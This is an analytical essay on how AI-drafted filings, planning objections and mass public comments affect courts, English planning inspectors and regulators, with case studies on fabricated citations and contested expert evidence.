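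Delays have not grown so far, but Levy told 404 Media in *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* that wider access may lead to longer waits. Only Congress can add federal judges. If cases take as long as before while the record of filings in each one grows, judges and their staff must be working more or spending less time on each filing. Clearer writing may offset some of this, as *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* reports that many judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on.

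None of this shows whether judges are right more or less often than before. In the earlier Bayes illustration, a judge who was right 80% of the time upheld 50 of 100 claims, 10 of them unsound. A judge who was right only 60% of the time would also uphold 50, but 20 of them would be unsound. The mix of results could therefore have stayed stable since 2022 even if accuracy had risen or fallen a lot.

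The data are even less informative about cases where the defendant also uses AI. Both federal studies tested only complaints, which plaintiffs write before the defendant responds. In 2025, 39,167 cases had a self-represented plaintiff facing an opponent not recorded as self-represented, and only 1,081 had self-represented parties on both sides. A self-represented plaintiff who may have used AI therefore typically faces a lawyer who may also have used it. To find out what happens when both sides use AI, researchers would have to test each side's filings in the same case, then have an expert in the subject assess whether the judge ruled correctly.

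## Planning and regulatory records since AI drafting became common

The American court data show more AI-drafted complaints but not whether defendants also used AI. English planning offers evidence from both sides, because developers, residents and councils all use AI. Planning disputes are also closer to the invented flood-risk appeal, since they often involve traffic, flooding or heritage. But the evidence is mostly individual examples, some from people who work with developers, and official statistics that do not record AI use.

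### From objection to inquiry

A planning application in England normally goes first to the local council, which publishes it and invites comments, including objections, from anyone. A council planning officer reads the comments and any specialist advice and writes a report. Officers decide most applications themselves, but controversial ones tend to go to a committee of councillors, who read the officer's report and usually hear a few short speeches before they vote.

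Planning officers do most of the reading. According to the University of Liverpool's *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (2025), individual submissions range from a few sentences to more than 100 pages, and officers have to combine them into a report that represents them all fairly. Councillors depend heavily on that report, so they judge much of the dispute from the officers' summary.

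Planning officers judge an objection on its planning merit. Longwall's newsletter article *How AI is slowing down the planning system* explains that they give an issue the same consideration whether one person raises it or dozens do. One letter with a photograph of a half-blocked culvert should therefore outweigh 500 letters that only express worry about flooding. Duck observes, however, that a large number of objections carries political weight with councillors even if the arguments are weak.

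If the council refuses permission, the applicant can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate. Residents have no equivalent right when the council grants permission, and can only ask the High Court to decide whether the council acted lawfully. Inspectors decide nearly all appeals on paper. In the year to June 2026, the Planning Inspectorate (2026) recorded 17,744 decisions on written appeals, 624 after hearings and 338 (fewer than 2%) after inquiries, the only procedure with formal cross-examination.

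Someone else at the Inspectorate sometimes studies the papers before the inspector does. In a case reported by Estates Gazette, an internal officer visited the site, reviewed the documents and recommended a decision, which the inspector was free to reject. Fairness did not require the Inspectorate to show the parties that recommendation, so they had no chance to correct the officer's understanding of their case.

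Most new written appeals will be limited to the evidence the council had, so both sides have a reason to file everything at the start, when the planning officer may be the only person who tests it.

A dispute can take a long time to go through these stages. In *Samuel David Launchbury v Secretary of State*, a High Court case, the council refused permission in September 2024. The hearing and site visit took place in June 2025, and the inspector allowed the appeal in late July. A court challenge followed within six weeks. Inquiries involve more preparation and financial risk. In a 2024 High Court case, a council faced orders to pay other parties' costs after its safety expert's evidence proved inadequate at an inquiry.

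### Objections for £45

Several companies now sell AI-written objections. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* reports that a service called Objector charges £45 and produces letters and committee speeches, while PlanningObjection.com charges £99 for a letter. According to Pinsent Masons' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections*, Objector ranks the possible objections by impact and asks for payment if it finds valid grounds. Its creators say they reduce errors by cross-checking the results of two AI systems. This should catch an appeal decision that only one system invented, but not a policy that both misread in the same way.

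Residents can also use a general chatbot. Longwall describes an application for new homes in the Midlands that drew more than 500 emails from one resident, all apparently AI-generated, including a 160-page critique of the developer's 35-page transport statement. At two minutes a page, an officer would need 70 minutes to read the statement and more than five hours for the critique. Longwall calls the critique "littered with errors, hallucinations and irrelevant information" but gives no examples, so readers cannot tell whether the critique also made a sound point about traffic.

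In another case, a resident objecting to 160 proposed homes accidentally sent the council their whole conversation with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had drafted an objection based on the resident's own concerns, and the resident then asked whether there was anything to add. ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the cumulative effect of development, none of which the resident had mentioned.

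Longwall finds this worrying because consultation is supposed to reveal what local people know and care about. However, a paid planning consultant would also suggest grounds that the client had not thought of, and if the site does flood, it hardly matters who mentioned it first. But the officer can no longer assume that an objection means somebody living nearby has seen a problem. If flood risk came from a chatbot's list of possible objections, the officer has something to check, but not the evidence a resident would give by writing that the lane floods every winter.

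Campaigns can multiply these objections. Peters, writing in the local government magazine The MJ, reports that a confirmed AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester. At three minutes each, they would take an officer 79 hours, or about two working weeks. Near-identical letters would be quicker to review, but the officer would still have to look for the few that contained something new.

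Some supposed objectors do not exist. Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist* describes how Aldo d'Aponte, the chief executive of a property company, pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to the London nightclub Heaven from invented neighbours. He received a 12-month conditional discharge and had to make a small payment. He was a businessman rather than a resident who could not afford a consultant. He was punished for inventing people, which is much easier to prove than making a misleading argument about noise or traffic.

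### The Wiltshire costs decision

A costs decision is an inspector's ruling on whether one party to an appeal must pay another's expenses. Longwall quotes at length from a Wiltshire decision in which the inspector suspected that an objector, identified as PK, had used AI without declaring it.

PK's statement of case was detailed and wide-ranging, and cited appeal decisions and case law at length. The inspector found its layout and wording "very different to anything I have encountered before". As far as the inspector knew, PK was not a planning professional, yet the document would have been a major task for even the most experienced consultant. The inspector had "serious concerns" that AI had produced it, and considered that using AI without declaring it would be unreasonable behaviour.

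These passages record a suspicion that PK used AI, not a finding. They do not identify a false statement in the document or give the result of the costs application. To justify a costs award, unreasonable behaviour must also have caused another party unnecessary expense.

The inspector doubted who had written the document because it was detailed and cited many authorities, yet its author had no professional training. Those features would once have suggested that a competent person had worked on the case. This reasoning puts amateurs at a disadvantage. A consultant could use AI to write the same document without arousing suspicion, because people expect consultants to write at length, while a retired lawyer who had written every word could be suspected unfairly.

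The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* asks for declarations of AI use and also warns that overuse can hide a party's main points from the inspector.

### Developers and councils

Developers use AI throughout their applications, according to Duck. It helps them write planning statements, heritage assessments and financial viability documents, particularly first drafts. Small companies may use it to avoid consultants' fees, so AI can help small developers catch up with large ones, as well as helping residents catch up with developers.

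A developer may use a viability document to argue that a scheme would not make enough money to pay for all the affordable housing the council wants. An error in the assumed sale prices could result in many fewer affordable homes, and a councillor would be unlikely to spot it. Duck points out that existing law does not clearly establish who is at fault if an officer relies on an AI-drafted appraisal containing an error.

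The detailed examples of bad AI drafting nevertheless involve objectors. Developers' consultants may check their drafts better, but their mistakes may also be harder to notice, because a wrong figure in a professional-looking appraisal doesn't invite suspicion the way a 160-page critique from one resident does.

Councils are adopting AI as well. *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), from England's housing ministry (MHCLG), describes a prototype developed with Google DeepMind and others. The prototype analyses an application and identifies the relevant policies and constraints, but leaves the decision to an officer. MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026) describes a trial in three councils that aims to cut decision times for routine applications, such as loft conversions, from eight weeks to four. Other tools summarise consultation responses. MHCLG's *Stress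 testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) reports that one took 16 minutes to do a task that took 18.5 hours by hand.

A homeowner, an objecting neighbour and the council could therefore all use AI on the same loft conversion application. The officer would then have an AI analysis of two AI-written documents, and all three systems might make the same mistake. But householder applications are usually simple, and an officer can check most of the disputed facts by visiting the house. The long technical objections are made to large housing schemes, while the prototype is mainly meant to speed up smaller cases.

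### What the appeal statistics can show

The table shows yearly totals of the Inspectorate's quarterly figures for appeals under section 78 of the planning act, the ordinary appeals against refusal. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, early in the second year shown.

| Year to June | Appeals received | Appeals decided | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,904 | 8,655 | 28% |
| 2023 | 10,275 | 9,281 | 29% |
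| 2024 | 9,603 | 9,885 | 28% |
| 2025 | 9,053 | 10,212 | 31% |
| 2026 | 9,570 | 9,718 | 31% |

The number of appeals rose by 5.7% in the latest year but remained below its level before ChatGPT was released. According to the Planning Inspectorate, the median decision time across all types of appeal fell from 25.9 weeks in April 2025 to 18.0 in March 2026. It was 18.1 weeks in June 2026.

Neither trend measures the effect of AI. Only applicants can bring these appeals, so objections that are easier to write would lead to more appeals only if they led councils to refuse more applications. According to MHCLG's *Planning applications in England* (2026), councils granted 87% of the applications they decided between January and March 2026, the same share as a year earlier. They also received 10% fewer applications, which leaves fewer refusals to appeal. AI could have made appeals easier to prepare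 at the same time without any visible effect on the total.

More inspectors and a smaller backlog could easily hide the effect of longer documents on decision times. The Inspectorate had the equivalent of 428 full-time inspectors in June 2026, up from 403 in July 2025, and open cases fell from 11,874 in April 2025 to 9,772 in June 2026. The mean decision time fell much less than the median and was still about 27 weeks in June 2026. The Inspectorate suggests that inspectors may be deciding new cases faster while also closing some very old ones.

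Success rates are no better as a guide. Inspectors allowed 57% of the section 78 appeals that went to an inquiry between April and June 2026, compared with 29% of written appeals. Inquiries deal with different schemes, usually with professional teams on both sides, and the 57% represents only 25 successful appeals, so the gap does not mean that cross-examination favours developers. A change from 28% to 31% across all procedures could reflect new housing policy or different kinds of refusals.

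The release also doesn't include counts of pages, objections or declarations of AI use. To find AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar appeals with and without long AI-generated submissions and record the hours the inspector spent on each.

### Access for residents and work for officers

Hannah George, a co-founder of Objector, says the service "levels the playing field" for residents who cannot afford planning consultants, according to The Negotiator. Duck also accepts that AI has reduced an imbalance, since developers already had professional advice. An imbalance like this was the case in which cheaper drafting could improve decisions in the contest in pages described earlier, provided the poorer side was often right.

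The price supports George's claim about access, because most households can afford £45 more easily than a consultant's fee. But filing a polished objection doesn't necessarily influence the decision. None of these accounts includes an AI-written objection that alerted an officer to a real problem and changed the result. Such cases may exist but go unreported, since an officer who finds a useful point in a letter has no reason to announce that AI wrote it.

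Access also depends on what the resident needs. A resident who knows that the culvert is blocked can use AI to find out which flood policy applies, but £45 does not buy a survey of the channel. The 160-page critique in the Midlands illustrates the difference, because an opponent usually needs a traffic count or a corrected calculation to challenge a transport statement.

The opposing complaint is that officers must read long and partly false material. Longwall points out that they must read and record even AI-generated comments with no planning merit. The Planning Advisory Service, which supports English councils, notes in *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* that councils report growing numbers of AI-generated comments. Duck cites Paul Smith, the managing director of a land company, who says individual schemes can attract thousands of lengthy objections based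 on similar templates. Smith's company has an interest in fewer objections, but the councils' reports are consistent with his account.

The burden seems real, but nobody has shown how large it is nationally. In November 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of AI-generated objections. The minister, Taylor, replied that the government knew of the concerns and was considering them, but gave no figures (*Planning Permission*, 2025).

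Councils decided 91% of major applications on time in early 2026, the same share as a year earlier. This is weak evidence that performance has held up, because "on time" means within 13 weeks or any longer period that the council and the applicant agreed. An officer could take another month to read objections under an agreed extension and still meet the target. Officers could also meet it by reading less carefully, which the statistics do not measure.

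False material may do more harm at committee than in the officer's report. The planning lawyer Sebastian Charles told The Guardian, in a comment repeated by The Negotiator, that councillors could easily believe AI-generated speeches "full of made-up case law and regulations". An officer can look up a case cited in a letter but has little time to check one mentioned in a speech, because the committee may vote the same evening. The risk is plausible, but The Negotiator gives no example of a committee making this mistake.

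Planning practitioners disagree less than the two positions suggest. Stafford's *The Tip of the AIceberg* summarises a discussion in which practitioners feared that AI-drafted objections would soon slow down the planning system, but also warned against losing sight of the public's right to take part. They noted that hundreds of people may comment on a scheme on Facebook while only a few submit a formal comment. AI could bring more of those people into the process, but their letters would be more useful if they described what the residents had seen themselves.

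### Appeals to an Irish commissioner

Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information decides appeals about requests for environmental information held by public bodies. In April 2026 the office stopped accepting appeals by email, so people had to use its web form or the post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) published internal messages in which officials discussed the change.

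The officials were partly concerned about accuracy. One wrote that appeals could be so long that staff were "at risk of missing something or misinterpreting it". The web form limits their length and makes the actual complaint easier to find. Another official doubted that the form would help, because people could paste AI text into it. A third was concerned that some people would struggle to use it. The office says that appellants with disabilities can get help from its access officer.

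The messages suggest that officials acted early rather than in response to a crisis. One official wrote that the office had not seen many such appeals but expected them to come. By November, a spokesperson was reporting a significant increase in AI use in submissions and correspondence, with some of the material inaccurate and much of it irrelevant. The spokesperson also said there was no evidence of a risk from automated appeals.

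The €50 fee for each appeal probably discourages people from filing many. Someone who filed 500 appeals would have to pay €25,000, whereas the Midlands resident could send 500 emails to the council for nothing. But the fee is the same for an appeal of one page or 100, so only the word limit discourages long appeals. Neither measure discourages false statements more than true ones. TheStory.ie gives no figures on how long staff spent on appeals before and after the change, or on whether their decisions became more accurate.

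### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The best-known American case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules to encourage a switch from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for electric models and charged them fees on gas ones. The district estimated that the rules would eventually prevent six tons of nitrogen oxide emissions a day and nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

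The board rejected the rules seven to five after receiving more than 20,000 opposing emails. It normally gets fewer than ten comments on an item. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility.

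Whether AI wrote the emails is still uncertain. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers it to clients. The district did not definitively conclude that the comments were AI-generated, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

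The evidence is better that some of the senders had not agreed to take part. The district's staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. People who had never heard of the campaign may also have been more or less likely to reply than those who had joined it. Several messages also came from the same CiviClick address under different names, and one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted.

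It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. The Los Angeles Times, citing people inside the agency, reported that they almost certainly influenced it, and Klink claimed that they had made the difference. But Klink had run the campaign and had reason to exaggerate its success. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the board meeting. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), written by someone who watched for hours, describes the speakers as apparently all real and divided on the rules. The board therefore also heard plenty of genuine opposition.

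Similar disputes have arisen elsewhere. Takemura reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written the emails. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had never sent the comments submitted in their names against air-quality rules. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying rules that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. As in Los Angeles, the timing does not prove that the campaign caused the delay.

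### Counting opinions and testing evidence

These campaigns are closer to a vote than to a technical argument. Twenty thousand emails are useful evidence to a board only if they come from many different people who hold the opinion expressed, so the main thing to check is who sent them. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told Planning Magazine that public engagement relies on "some friction, some effort" to show that people care. Without that effort, a large number of comments is a weaker sign of public feeling, even if every sender is real.

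A ballot avoids some of these problems because officials register each voter and count each vote once. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, compares mass comments with 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026. Voters chose to limit development in 40 of them. But Sanchez does not recommend ballots for ordinary planning decisions, because a yes-or-no vote cannot settle details such as noise limits or water sources.

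The number of supporters should not matter when the evidence is technical. If one person shows that the district has added up its emission figures wrongly, the board should correct them even if 20,000 others disagree. The sender's identity also matters less if somebody can repeat the calculation. None of the accounts of the Los Angeles campaign describes the emails as containing a rival estimate of pollution or deaths. The case is therefore evidence about how officials respond to apparent public pressure. It is of little use for judging AI debate, where nobody counts supporters.

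Letters in a planning case can be taken as evidence of both local feeling and fact. In the flood-risk appeal, 500 AI-written letters might repeat a claim from one AI-generated report that the culvert is half blocked. Councillors could treat the letters as a sign of strong local feeling and also as 500 separate confirmations of the claim. The letters would be weak evidence of the feeling and would add no evidence about the culvert beyond the original report.

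A closer comparison with AI debate would be a licensing hearing, or a rate case, in which a regulator decides what a utility may charge after both sides submit financial models. The closest case described here is the examination of H2 Teesside, a proposed hydrogen plant in north-east England. For nationally significant infrastructure projects like this one, inspectors examine the evidence for up to six months and a minister makes the decision. Duck reports that the inspector asked all parties in writing whether they had used AI in their submissions, but does not give their answers or describe any dispute over AI-written technical evidence.

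Robbie Owen, an infrastructure lawyer at Pinsent Masons, fears that AI will add to the "reams of submissions" that parties already file at each deadline in such examinations. Each deadline also lets the other side reply, so an opponent with enough time and expertise could expose errors that a planning committee would miss. The H2 Teesside record would be more informative if it showed which technical claims came from AI, who challenged them, and whether the challenge changed the inspector's advice.

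## Cases in which an opponent or judge tested doubtful technical material

Unlike the planning statistics, judgments sometimes record who challenged a technical claim, at what stage, and how they found the fault. The best planning example did not involve AI.

### The Halton inquiry

The developer MJ Gleeson applied to build 139 homes in Runcorn, near a large chemicals complex. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, objected. Halton Borough Council resolved to approve the homes anyway, relying on its own policy on chemical risks and on advice from DNV, a risk consultancy. Ministers took over the decision, and an inquiry opened in January 2022.

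According to the High Court's judgment in *Halton Borough Council, R (on the application of)* (2024), the HSE's barrister cross-examined the council's expert, Mr Hopwood of DNV, on the third day of the inquiry, in a session closed for national security reasons. The council had filed Hopwood's written evidence five months earlier, and the HSE had filed a rebuttal in December. Under cross-examination, Hopwood agreed that if he were the inspector, he would have to advise ministers strongly against granting permission. The council withdrew its support the next day, and the developer withdrew the application three days later.

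A few hours of questioning achieved what years of written argument had not. The Court of Appeal's *Halton Borough Council, R (on the application of)* (2025) notes that the HSE had been making its objections for decades, and that the council's lawyers had met Hopwood several times to discuss both sides' evidence. But the HSE knew what to ask because it had its own specialists and a senior barrister. Hopwood was there in person, understood the subject, and owed his first duty to the inspector.

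The decisive point was also one that an inspector could understand. Hopwood accepted that the council's policy did not follow the principles in national planning guidance, which inspectors know well. As the Court of Appeal observed, this concession was about the policy's validity, not public safety, which was the subject of his evidence. Nobody ever decided whether the homes would have been safe. The case is therefore good evidence that cross-examination can expose a conflict with a published standard, but weaker evidence that it can expose a mistake in a risk calculation.

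A Planning Inspectorate official later ordered the council to pay costs to the HSE and to Viridor, a company with a plant nearby, on the ground that the council should have made sure its expert could withstand cross-examination. The High Court upheld the orders, but the Court of Appeal allowed the council's appeal in December 2025. The court reasoned that a party hires an expert because it lacks the expertise itself, so it need not second-guess that expert without some reason for doubt, such as an obvious flaw. The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in May 2026 (*R (on the application of Halton Borough Council)*, UK Supreme Court, 2026).

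A party whose expert evidence is discredited will therefore often pay nothing towards its opponent's costs. This protects parties who rely honestly on experts, but it weakens the assumption that whoever puts forward a falsehood is penalised for it. The court was considering reliance on "an apparently competent expert", so a party that relied on a chatbot might find it harder to use the same defence.

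AI could also make cross-examination less revealing. English barristers may discuss the evidence with a witness but must not rehearse it. In *R v FGD* (2026), a prosecution witness had used AI to generate questions challenging their own account, with suggested answers. Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to* reports that the court overturned an order halting the prosecution but warned that such preparation can amount to prohibited coaching. An expert who prepared this way might find a real mistake and correct it before the hearing, or might learn to deflect questions about it.

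### Horizon and the missing records

The Post Office's prosecutions of its branch managers, known as sub-postmasters, show what can happen when the defence lacks the HSE's advantages. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people using figures from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office itself prosecuted most of them. Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing, but English criminal courts at that time presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it was not.

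At her trial in 2010, Seema Misra had a barrister and a computing expert, and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. Her expert could suggest ways Horizon might have failed, but he lacked the records to show that any of these failures had happened. Days before the trial, Post Office lawyers had received a report of a fault that stopped branch accounts from balancing. The fault was in a later version of Horizon than the one that produced her figures, but the report would have given the defence a reason to demand more records. The defence never saw it, and the jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000.

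Lee Castleton, another sub-postmaster, represented himself when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000. In 2007 a judge accepted the Horizon figures, and Castleton became liable for costs of £321,000.

The same adversarial procedure eventually exposed the faults. In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants with commercial funding obtained Fujitsu's internal logs of known errors, and their expert used the logs to show how the system had failed. Mr Justice Fraser ruled in their favour in 2019, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. Most of the claimants' £57.75 million settlement went on legal and funding costs.

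Horizon differs from an obfuscated argument because people could find the errors, and Fujitsu's engineers had recorded many of them. The defendants needed the logs and someone who could read them, and better arguments would not have replaced either. An AI system could now help an expert search thousands of log entries for faults, but only after the other side discloses the logs. The residents in the flood-risk appeal would face a similar problem if the developer filed a commercial flood model's results without the files needed to run the model.

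### A chatbot's calculation in *Matter of Weber*

*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York. A beneficiary's expert estimated the losses from the trustee's decision to keep a property in the Bahamas, and used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check the figures. When he testified, he could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, and could not explain how it worked or which sources it had used.

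The judge then asked Copilot himself, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and $951,051.34. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, so that the court can decide whether to admit it. He also found the expert's evidence unreliable for reasons unrelated to Copilot, including the expert's lack of experience with property.

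The judge could see without financial training that Copilot had given three different answers to the same question. But the highest answer was only 0.3% above the lowest, a difference too small to matter much in a dispute of this size. Repeating the calculation also could not resolve the harder question of whether the trustee should have sold the property and put the money in a fund at all. If Copilot had given the same wrong answer three times, the test would have made it look reliable.

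### Sources that do not exist

Fabricated citations have produced far more cases than unexplained calculations. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, opponents of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) asked a federal court to block the law. The state filed a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The opposing lawyers found the problem by looking for one of the articles in the journal that had supposedly published it.

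Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o to draft the declaration and that it had apparently filled in places he had marked for a citation. He stood by his conclusions. In January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. The state still won that round, because on the same day she declined, for other reasons, to block the law.

Other cases have ended the same way. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin says that some lawyers still win despite hallucinations "because they were right on the merits". The article also describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a course about AI, but granted part of his motion.

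In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English homelessness case, the council's lawyers could not find five of the authorities cited against them. They asked for copies, but the other side dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. Duck describes the authorities as AI-generated. The barrister who had cited them denied using AI, but the High Court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately invented the cases.

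At the same hearing, the court dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had not checked it. One of the false authorities was attributed to the judge handling the claim, so she was unusually well placed to recognise that it was false.

A fabricated citation creates extra work even when someone catches it. Duck reports that in *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath* (2025) the court found that a single fabricated authority had added significantly to the work of the court and the opposing party. If a party can generate an invented case in a minute and the opponent needs an hour to establish that it does not exist, ten of them would take more than a working day of the opponent's time.

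Professional training has not prevented these mistakes. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The reference apparently came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Lawyers can therefore pick up a false authority without opening a chatbot, and they have to find the judgment itself to verify a case, because a web search is no longer enough.

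### Errors that reached the decision

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a woman asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the case. The judge refused and signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, which relied on two cases that did not exist. The wife pointed this out on appeal. The husband's lawyer responded with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were to fake cases or to real ones that did not support the point. The Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500.

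The trial judge could have checked both cases in minutes. But American judges often ask the winning side to draft an order, and a judge who has already decided to refuse a request has little reason to doubt the draft. The wife had a strong reason to check it, and she could because the order named the authorities it relied on. By contrast, an inspector who had privately relied on a bad flood estimate might never mention it.

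A judge's experience can provide some protection when the problem is how material is presented. In *R v Gibson* (2026), a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a personal statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that the prosecution relied on the statement at sentencing. The judge seems to have recognised it as advocacy and used only two facts from it, that the offender had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he would kill her.

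Both facts came from her interview, so the Court of Appeal could confirm that Copilot had not invented them. The offender had appealed partly on the ground that the statement was drafted with AI. The court called the officer's conduct "deplorable", but it decided that the statement had not increased the 44-month sentence and rejected that ground.

In 2025 an Arizona judge, by contrast, praised an AI-generated video shown in court by the family of Christopher Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage shooting. In it, Pelkey appeared to speak about forgiveness. His sister wrote the words, and AI supplied his likeness and voice. The judge said "I love that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI delivers victim-impact statement in US* (2025). He then imposed a sentence a year longer than prosecutors had requested.

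CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that an appeal court has since ordered a new sentencing hearing because the video was not reliable. The judge may have had other reasons for the extra year, but the two sentencing judges responded very differently to AI-generated emotional material, and the correction in the Arizona case took more than a year.

Sometimes a non-expert can spot the use of AI from the text itself. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes an asylum appeal in which a witness's letter ended with an offer to adapt it into a formal affidavit. The tribunal judge noticed the offer and asked about it. The witness said he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it into English, and had his daughter compare the two versions. The Home Office's representative argued that the witness had claimed more about the appellant's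 political activities than the appellant had, but did not argue that the translation made the letter less reliable. The leftover sentence revealed the use of AI, but finding that possible weakness required comparing the two people's accounts.

### What the trackers count

Charlotin keeps the largest list of such cases. Vaquill, a legal technology company, reported that the list contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. The list had 1,352 in April, so it grew by more than 60% in about six months.

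Matthew Lee, a barrister, tracks confirmed and suspected UK cases of AI-hallucinated or false citations. His count rose from 76 in early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) to 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). The totals differ partly because the Bureau covered one year and fewer courts.

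These totals do not show whether an opponent or a judge usually finds the fault. Opponents found it in *Kohls*, *Ayinde* and *Shahid*, and the judge found it in the asylum appeal, but a few well-known cases cannot establish a pattern. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* analyses 342 American cases up to October 2025 and reports that in most of them the court treated AI use as implied. That finding concerns how courts attributed the error to AI and does not show who first noticed it.

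Burton also found that 91% of the cases involved invented cases or citations. The share among all AI errors in court could be lower if opponents and judges catch invented citations more often than other errors. Suppose 1,000 filings contain an invented citation and another 1,000 contain a wrong modelling assumption. If 60% of the invented citations and 5% of the wrong assumptions are caught, the reports will include 600 invented citations and 50 wrong assumptions. Invented citations will then make up about 92% of reported errors, although the two kinds were equally common.

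Reported cases also make detection look more reliable than it is, because errors that nobody notices never enter a tracker. Charlotin states that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers, with a few exceptions, only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It also misses some successes, such as when a lawyer spots a false case and persuades the other side to withdraw it before the hearing. Even Halton left a public record mainly because the parties later fought about costs. Calculating a detection rate from the database's totals would therefore require an estimate of how many errors went unnoticed.

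### Why a wrong assumption is harder to find

A judge or opponent can check a citation by looking up the case name and date in a legal database. If the case is not there, the citation is almost certainly false. This requires no knowledge of the subject, so a resident who has never heard of a particular planning appeal can still find out whether it took place.

Dolan and Hill say that AI submissions more often cite real authorities that are irrelevant, or that never considered the point they supposedly establish. These errors take longer to check because somebody has to read the judgment. Checking with another AI system may not be enough. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that look up sources still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Current tools may do better, but an opponent still needs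 to read the source when the answer matters.

A modelling assumption cannot be looked up in a database. Suppose the developer's flood model has 200 settings and each run takes four hours. Changing the settings one at a time would take 800 hours of computing. If the error appeared only when two settings were wrong together, there would be 19,900 pairs to try. AI can automate the runs, but they would only show which settings affect the answer. Finding the right values requires measurements from the river, or someone with enough experience of similar rivers to recognise an unlikely figure.

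A bad assumption may also fall within the range that competent people accept. If one hydrologist would assume that 30% of rain runs off a field and another would assume 50%, the developer can choose the lower figure without lying. An opponent who objects will start an argument between experts. A judge can punish the use of an invented study much more confidently than a choice of this kind.

### AI on both sides

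None of these cases is known to have depended on two rival AI-generated technical analyses. Such disputes may already be fairly common, but the trackers would not show this because they list cases in which a court commented on faulty AI material. They would omit a hearing in which both sides used AI competently, or one in which both sides' systems made the same mistake and nobody noticed.

The existing cases suggest which errors would be found in the flood-risk appeal. If the residents' analysis cited an appeal decision that did not exist, the developer's lawyers would probably find the error and tell the inspector, much as the inspector in the Wiltshire costs decision became suspicious of an amateur's long list of authorities. The inspector might then distrust everything in the residents' analysis, including a correct claim about the culvert. The developer's choice of statistical method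 could go unchallenged.

Some of that distrust would be reasonable, since people who have not checked their citations may not have checked their calculations either. But courts can use fabricated citations as a warning only while careless parties keep filing them. Software that removes false references before filing would save courts a good deal of work, but it would not correct a wrong flood estimate, and the document containing that estimate would look more trustworthy.

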